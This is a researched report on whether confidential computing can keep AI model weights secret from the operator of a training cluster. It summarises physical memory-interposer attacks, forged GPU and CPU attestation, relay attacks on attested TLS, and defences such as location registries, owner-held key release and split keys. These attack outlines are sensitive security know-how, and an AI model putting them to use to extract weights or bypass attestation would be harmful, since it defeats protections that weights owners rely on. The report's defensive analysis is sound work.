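Earlier work estimated that tapping server memory cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues show in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists can do it with second-hand parts. Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system kernel. An outsider would need a second break-in for that, but an operator already controls the kernel.

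The attacks succeed because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address gives the same encrypted result until the key changes, so someone who can watch the memory traffic learns when values repeat. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this, but the server version had to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption, so servers with these processors will probably keep the weakness for as long as they run.

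AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a guest's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks attacks by host software. Chuang and colleagues bypassed this protection by observing the memory connection directly.

### Why GPU attestation failed too

A weights owner using NVIDIA's confidential mode normally checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to sign a processor report for a protected guest that didn't exist. They could also present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Together, the two reports passed attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection.

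This did not require breaking into the GPU. A key broker that applied its policy correctly could still accept the two reports and send the key for the weights to ordinary software that the operator could read.

An operator might need to attack only one of its processors. With that processor's key, it could make a false guest look genuine and add it to the training job, where the other guests would send it the weights. The operator would not have to touch the memory of the real training servers.

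The three studies covered Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera processors have a similar weakness. A stronger link between the GPU's report and the guest's would presumably stop someone from using a report from another machine, but it wouldn't help the verifier recognise a processor report signed with a stolen key.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel said TEE.fail doesn't change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. AMD had given the Battering RAM researchers the same response in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

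The companies that make server TEEs designed them for data centres, where the operator is supposed to provide physical security. This works well for a customer who mainly fears a hacker in the hypervisor or an administrator without physical access to the server. But a weights owner who fears the operator would still be relying on that operator not to open the server, because confidential computing removes the need to trust the operator's hypervisor but not its physical security.

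A chip maker can still choose to fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for another attack that needs physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra layer of defence. AMD could fix the flaw this way because it was in firmware, whereas deterministic encryption is part of the processor's circuitry.

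A large cloud company would arguably never use these attacks, because the risk of exposure seems a strong deterrent when it has thousands of customers to lose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, calls the attacks "loud" because several people would have to know about them. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, as saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." The deterrent is weaker for an AI lab that runs its own machines and has no outside customers.

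The post's author worries more about secret legal orders, and notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. An order to attach hardware to a server would be a different kind of demand, so that figure is weak evidence of how often such orders might be issued. The author also speculates that chip makers keep the root keys of their processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states more directly that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. If so, a government that could compel both the chip maker and the operator might not need an interposer.

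Some later attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* reports a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that secret could presumably sign attestation reports claiming any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. In another attack, Fabricked, a malicious host that controls the boot firmware could read confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and forge their attestation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. An operator could approve malicious boot firmware for its own fleet.

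### Connections that end at another machine

A weights owner has to connect to a server it has never seen before releasing a key to it. Ordinary secure connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the server presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS also requires the server to show what software it is running.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a proposed internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what the server is running but not which server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Usama and Peg (2026) add that the measurements leave out the server's name, and that the connection could be diverted to another data centre.

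Diverting a connection to another server may be harmless if that server is equally secure. Sakurai argues that it matters only when somebody can physically attack the other server. An operator has many such machines and also controls the network. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all attested TLS connections. TEE.fail showed that equipment costing under $1,000 is enough to compromise one.

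In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe a separate problem, the relay attack, in which the client receives genuine evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another. They studied protocols that send the evidence during the handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption. Using the program ProVerif, they analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and found all seven insecure. In the published vulnerability, the attacker has extracted the server's temporary TLS key.

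Sakurai argues that getting that key from a well-built system would take a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues think poor random numbers could also expose it, and cite a flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors returned predictable values while reporting success. The disagreement matters for outside attackers, but an operator already has physical access.

One affected system is Cocos AI, which lets several parties compute together on private data. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, discuss the limits of their design. By September 2026, the responses to the relay attacks were as follows:

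| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a first advisory in March 2026 and two more, rated critical, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | The developers archived it in July |
| TLS-a draft standard | Its authors withdrew it in July |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published an advisory in July, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered it vulnerable |
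| Privasys | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September, and also published an advisory on diversion |
| Meta's AI | Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered it vulnerable |

The relay vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. TEE.fail has no score, probably because the chip makers consider it out of scope, so the missing score doesn't mean it is less dangerous. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues nevertheless take such comparisons as evidence that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing.

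They recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, over the finished connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, TLSLatch, which is designed for existing applications. It checks that the server's part of the key agreement came from inside the protected virtual machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. This should prevent relay attacks, but the client would still have to trust the processor's attestation key.

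### What Google assumes about physical access

Google has planned for attackers inside its data centres, and it counts repair staff and contractors among the threats because they have legitimate reasons to open machines. The risks it lists include somebody connecting a debugging tool to the motherboard and reading data as the processor handles it.

Google's custom boards make this harder by leaving off debugging connectors and signalling when somebody inserts or removes certain parts. The data centres also have metal detectors to catch anyone carrying storage devices out.

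Google's general rule is to trust what is inside a chip's package and distrust every connector, circuit board and cable outside it. An attacker could tamper with the relatively slow link to a separate chip like Titan, so Google is adopting Caliptra to put the root of trust inside the package.

This makes measurements harder to fake, but the main memory is still outside the package. Google relies on encryption to protect that memory. It described this architecture in September 2024, a year before the interposer studies. Even a processor with a perfect internal root of trust could have its memory in slots that accept an interposer.

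The alarms on these boards also report to Google, so they help against a rogue technician but not against work that management has ordered.

### Proof of a machine's location

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check whether a TEE is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. Normal attestation doesn't provide this information. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the boot firmware for its confidential virtual machines. When the paper was written, anyone with a suitable processor could run that firmware in a basement and get an Intel report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

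Azure's attestation evidence includes a signature chain showing that a virtual machine is running in Azure. AWS signs Nitro's attestation itself, which likewise ties the attestation to AWS.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a more general method. The organisation that manages a machine gets the processor's unique chip ID from signed evidence and issues a certificate for it. A verifier does normal attestation, then checks that the ID in the evidence matches a certificate from the organisation. In tests on Intel systems, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

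This would stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one of Google's. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help much, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If a machine later left the data centre, the organisation could revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

Several other schemes provide similar evidence:

- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** are signed statements that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a standard format, and Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced a first tool for extracting the machines' IDs.
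- **AMD's versioned loaded endorsement key** ties a report to a particular cloud company, but AMD seems to offer it only to cloud companies.
- **Data Center Execution Assurance**, which the paper *Proof of Cloud (2025)* proposes, links a confidential virtual machine to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai notes that reading the TPM takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and gives attackers another component to target.

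In each scheme, the operator decides which machines to vouch for. Sakurai leaves attacks on the organisation's own machines out of scope and makes the organisation responsible for its physical security. The operator could accurately certify to a remote weights owner that the chip is genuine and in a guarded building, and still be able to open the server whenever it likes.

Big operators already have much of the information a location registry would need. Google keeps a record of each machine's hardware, and Microsoft's Project Odyssey tracks security chips down to the rack. A weights owner could use those records to rule out machines elsewhere. The owner would also need to know who had opened the listed machines, and the operator controls that information too.

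### Could an outsider keep the registry?

The Proof of Cloud Alliance reduces any one operator's control by having several organisations jointly manage a signed list of chip IDs and their locations. They can add entries but not rewrite old ones. Each new entry requires a majority vote and evidence, such as a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag.

An auditor's visit can establish that a particular chip was in a particular building on a particular day, but not what happened before or afterwards. The operator might have extracted the chip's attestation key before the auditor arrived. For Intel machines, the auditor could require a factory reset during the visit, which changes the machine's ID and invalidates endorsements of the old one.

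Watching the machines afterwards would take more work. Suppose a cluster has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and technicians open each server once a year on average. That is about 34 openings a day. A TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the forum post, and KU Leuven says Battering RAM can leave no trace, so a monthly inspection could easily miss either one. The auditor would need to supervise each repair, or have seals and cameras that the operator's staff couldn't bypass undetected.

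That might be practical in a building used for a single training run, with its own repair staff and a locked stock of spare parts. It would be much harder in a general cloud data centre, where technicians need to reach thousands of customers' machines quickly. The weights owner would also need to choose auditors who don't depend on the operator for their income, and to have the right to stop releasing keys if the operator locked the auditors out.

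## What would turn an attested fleet into a confidential training cluster

An operator could keep most of its fleet integrity program in a confidential training cluster, but it would have to add protections for memory, network traffic and checkpoints. It would also have to give up some decisions it now makes alone, above all the decision to release a decryption key, and this would be harder.

| Part of the cluster | What to do with it | Reason |
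|---|---|---|
| Chip identities | Keep | The operator still has to catch counterfeit and swapped parts |
| Firmware measurement | Keep | It makes the host harder for an outsider to take over |
| Revocation | Keep, and give the weights owner a separate version | Each party has to be able to withdraw its own approvals |
| Repair automation | Keep, for host software | The host can't read the weights, so the operator can reinstall it freely |
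| Approval of the policy | Hand over | The operator could otherwise approve a guest that copies weights |
| Verification | Hand over | The operator could otherwise report a pass that never happened |
| Key release | Hand over | Anyone who can obtain the key can decrypt the checkpoints |
| Memory isolation | Add to every node | A single unprotected node may receive the whole model |
| Encryption between nodes | Add | The operator runs the switches |
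| Checkpoint protection | Add, inside the guest | The operator stores the files |

### Who approves the software and releases the key

If every node isolates the guest's memory, the weights owner needs a say only over what the guest's attestation covers, including the GPU's firmware, and over the firmware of any NICs that join the protected environment. The operator can still choose the host's kernel, BMC firmware and repair tools by itself.

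Waiting for the owner's approval would delay some updates. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in its GPU firmware and the operator installs the fix overnight. Guests that restart on the updated machines report a version that isn't in the owner's policy, so they get no key until the owner approves that version. The owner could avoid the delay by accepting any recent version that NVIDIA has signed, but would then trust future releases that nobody outside NVIDIA has examined.

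The owner also has to withdraw approval of old guest images. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running finished models inside TEEs, describes an attack in which an attacker starts a retired guest image that has a known flaw. If the key service still accepts that image, it releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to steal the weights. An operator could easily try this because it decides which images start on its machines.

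Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Where it runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's key service | It may already support the cloud's attestation | The cloud company could bypass the policy, and a thief with the owner's administrator account could edit it |
| On the weights owner's own machine | The operator doesn't control it | The owner has to build it securely and check attestation correctly |
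| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves | The service may have no permanent place to store the key |

The paper interprets RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models as requiring the last option. That could be risky in training, because if the key existed only in the memory of running guests, a power cut across the cluster would destroy it and nobody could read the checkpoints again. The owner would presumably want a backup of the key and would have to decide who should hold it.

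Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs decrypting. This would be awkward in a large training run, because nodes fail often and their replacements need keys.

### Protecting checkpoints

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines common security standards for single-owner training clusters. It notes that a checkpoint is both the way to recover a long training run and a portable copy of the model, and it recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strong access controls. Those controls help against thieves, but to keep the operator out, the guest still has to encrypt each checkpoint itself.

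Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed the safe limits of some encryption methods. AES-GCM, a very common one, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message. A 2 TB checkpoint would therefore need at least 30 messages, and a long run might save thousands of checkpoints. The guests would have to change keys periodically and track which key decrypts each file.

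### How outsiders could check the software

A weights owner that approves a measurement needs to know what the measured software does. Microsoft and others have developed three ways to help with this, but have mostly applied them to firmware and a few confidential services.

The first is a public log of releases. Microsoft runs Code Transparency Services, a ledger inside TEEs whose old entries can't be changed. A key broker could refuse to release keys to any software whose hash is missing from such a log. An operator that wanted to use a guest with a copying tool would then have to publish the tool's hash, leaving permanent evidence. But somebody would still have to read the source code behind each entry to find the tool.

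Independent reviewers can do some of that reading. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up OCP SAFE, a program in which approved security firms review a manufacturer's firmware and issue endorsements that others can verify. An endorsement shows that a named firm examined the firmware, which is much better than relying on the manufacturer's word, but the firm may still have missed flaws.

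Anyone can look for mistakes in an open-source design such as Caliptra's without asking Microsoft or NVIDIA for permission. But a chip maker could add something to the design before manufacturing it, and a buyer can't check a finished chip by hashing it.

Software is easier to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a fully reproducible build, in which anyone who builds the same source code gets exactly the same file. The operator could build the guest image, and the weights owner could rebuild it and compare the hashes. Otherwise, whoever builds the image could slip in something that isn't in the source. As a fallback, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or using an image that a third party has built and others have checked.

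| Evidence | What it establishes | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | Which releases the operator has put on record | What each release does |
| OCP SAFE endorsement | An approved firm reviewed this firmware | Whether it missed a flaw |
| Open-source design | What the published design does | Whether the chip matches the design |
| Reproducible build | The program matches the source code | Whether the source code is safe |

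All four would be more useful for a guest than for an ordinary host, whose hypervisor can read the weights anyway.

Even for a guest, training code is harder to review than inference code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed inference program to work with many models and rarely change. Researchers probably change training code much more often, and each change could add a way for weights to leak.

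### What the SL5 standard asks for

RAND defined five security levels for AI labs. The highest, SL5, should plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for that level, concentrating on those that take years to prepare. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

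The design puts everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, into "Weight Enclaves" with no outside network connection. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside it. Two cleared people must be present in the area at all times.

The AI chips have to protect the weights even if the host is hostile. Each chip must control which memory the host can reach, and must block the host's access to protected memory before decrypting anything. Chips must encrypt the links between them and authenticate one another without relying on the host. They must also resist physical tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data.

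Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor. They mention Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes this dependence.

They also describe a threat that signing alone can't stop. A training job consists of many small operations, such as copying a block of memory or writing a result where the host can collect it. Each may be legitimate on its own, but a hostile host could run them in an order that copies the weights out. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or engineers could combine small operations into larger ones and check that these don't leak. It isn't yet clear that either method would be practical for training.

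The standard comes closest to describing a confidential training cluster, but it mainly protects a lab from spies, thieves and dishonest employees. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It would give an outside owner of the weights little assurance, because the operator would again be judging itself.

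### What the other published requirements cover

None of the other documents specifies a whole confidential cluster either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and the links between accelerators out of scope. The Foundation for American Innovation studies training clusters and finds that common standards don't fit them well, because the standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside. Accelerator networks also lack the inspection points that the standards assume. The think tank recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards and giving BMCs and other management systems the highest level of protection.

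The clearest account of key release is in NIST's draft by Bartock and colleagues, where the data owner, or whoever relies on the attestation, sets the policy. In their example, the key broker and the key management system behind it each apply their own policy, so they could belong to different organisations.

The example takes shortcuts that a real deployment couldn't. It skips the check of the broker's network certificate and keeps passwords in an unencrypted file, which the draft warns against in production. Intel supplies the processor and the software for both the attestation and the broker. A weights owner who copied the design would still trust Intel for most of it, even if the cloud company couldn't get the key.

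### The Weight Custody Manifest

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has released a standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for weights that leave their builder's servers. Pogorelec (2026) describes it in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The builder signs a list of conditions and sends the weights encrypted. A key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation, much as in NIST's example. The processor has to sign evidence that meets the builder's conditions, and so does the GPU if the builder requires it. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The weights owner therefore controls policy and key release, as it would have to in a confidential training cluster.

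OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration, however, only runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Pogorelec also notes that the standard can't detect a signing key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

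The standard also seems better suited to delivering a finished model than to training one. A training cluster would have to repeat the exchange for thousands of guests and then control what they send to one another.

### What engineers would lose

Engineers normally investigate a failed training job by connecting a debugger or reading a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory from the moment it failed. Either one could expose model weights.

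Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a guest in debug mode can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably also decrypt them outside the TEE. The key broker therefore has to refuse keys to guests in debug mode. Engineers could debug a copy of the cluster that holds worthless weights, but some faults appear only at full scale. The guest could also encrypt crash dumps so that only the weights owner could read them, but the operator's engineers would then have to ask the owner for help.

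Telemetry, the measurements engineers use to find slow or faulty machines, poses a similar problem. Temperatures and error counts should be fairly safe, but free-form log messages could carry pieces of the model, so the guest would need a fixed list of what it can report. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies two barriers to using confidential computing, the lack of suitable monitoring tools and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the TEE.

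Repairs would take longer too. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* notes that if someone switches off a GPU's "ready" setting after attestation, the driver fails to load, and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine. The virtual machine would then need to pass attestation again and get its key before rejoining the job. Replacing a broken GPU would be harder still if the owner's policy named individual chips, because the owner would have to approve the replacement.

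### When the lab is the operator

If an AI lab owns its data centre, there is no outside weights owner to take over the policy and the keys. The lab can give them to a separate department, which would stop a rogue engineer in the infrastructure team, but management could still instruct both departments to cooperate.

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for sensitive operations on weights, and suggest splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can act alone. The same method can divide a key among institutions. Let K be the key, a a random number and p a large prime. Three institutions receive these shares, each as a remainder after division by p:

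s₁ = K + a

s₂ = K + 2a

s₃ = K + 3a

One share gives no information about K, because a could be anything. Any two shares are enough to work out K. For example, the first two institutions can calculate it as 2s₁ − s₂.

Each institution would check the guest's attestation itself and send its share to the guest in encrypted form, so that the key would exist only in protected memory. The institutions shouldn't combine their shares on an ordinary computer, because whoever ran it could copy the key. The lab could hold one share, and the others could go to, say, an independent auditor and a partner in the project.

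Requiring two shares out of three also improves reliability. If each institution's service works 99% of the time and failures are independent, at least two will be available about 99.97% of the time. Requiring all three would lower this to about 97%, and failed nodes would sometimes have to wait for their keys. However, any two institutions could collude.

The outside institutions would also have to approve the training code, because otherwise the lab could add a line that saves the weights unencrypted. This may be the hardest part to accept, since a lab racing its competitors wouldn't want an auditor to read its most valuable research or delay an experiment by a day.

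The lab's access would remain restricted after training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest encrypting the finished weights inside the TEE that trained them, so that no unencrypted copy exists outside it. The alternative they describe is to train on well-defended ordinary servers and then destroy the unencrypted copy. That is much easier, but outsiders would have to trust that the lab hadn't made another copy first.

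Gekker and colleagues propose stronger protection for finished models, a "secure weight module" that stores the weights and runs the model inside a single tamper-resistant device. Nobody has built one for a frontier model, and the tamper resistance alone might take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The proposal focuses on inference, so it wouldn't keep weights secret during training.

### Should a lab do something simpler first?

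A lab might get more protection, sooner, by vetting its staff and limiting how much data can leave the building. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rate possible AI security projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 leading projects whose scores the paper lists. It scored 0.02, compared with 0.48 for government-supported background checks.

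The formula explains some of this difference:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project scores lower if other people are already working on it. Microsoft and OpenAI have a major collaboration on confidential inference, as do Amazon and Anthropic, so one more project may add little even if the technology is valuable. A lab deciding whether to buy confidential GPUs also faces a different question from someone deciding which research to fund. The ratings came from small groups, with 14 people at the workshop rating importance and seven others judging effort. Several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

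Limits on outbound data are probably the best alternative. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that physically caps the traffic leaving a Weight Enclave. With a cap of half a megabit per second, sending out the weights of a 2 TB model would take about a year, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 16,000 tokens of text per second, which would be plenty for many internal uses. A thief who stored each weight less precisely, in half a byte instead of two bytes, could finish in about three months, so the cap should allow for this.

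Such a cap doesn't depend on flawless TEEs, and a lab could install it without waiting for new chips. This matters because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the current path probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The main drawback is for training across several sites, because the SL5 draft requires any larger transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media.

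A lab that mainly fears foreign spies and dishonest employees should probably start with these measures. They do much less for a weights owner that fears the operator. The operator employs the people it vets, and its management can remove the cap or order someone to carry a drive out of the building.

### Questions for a provider

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* is a useful starting point for judging a provider's claim that it can't read a customer's weights. It requires fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest image, its launch settings and the firmware. The key service may release the key only if all of this evidence matches the policy. A training cluster also raises questions about traffic, checkpoints and physical access.

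The table compares an ordinary attested fleet with a Vera Rubin rack in confidential mode on eight questions. The rack's entries are for a customer that runs its own key broker.

| Question | Ordinary attested fleet | Rack of confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Can host software read the weights in memory? | Yes | No, if the hardware works as designed |
| Who can decrypt traffic between servers? | The operator | Nobody outside the protected domain within the rack. Between racks, it depends on the guests |
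| Who decides which software is acceptable? | The operator | The weights owner, for the guest |
| Who checks the evidence? | The operator | A verifier the weights owner chooses |
| Who can release the decryption key? | The operator, by default | The weights owner |
| Can the weights owner find out what the approved software does? | Usually not | Yes for a guest with public source and a reproducible build, but NVIDIA's GPU firmware has been closed |
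| Who can read checkpoints and crash dumps? | The operator | Only the weights owner and approved guests, if the guest encrypts them first |
| Who can open the server? | The operator | The operator |

Several of the answers about the rack would change if the customer used the operator's key service, even with every GPU in confidential mode.
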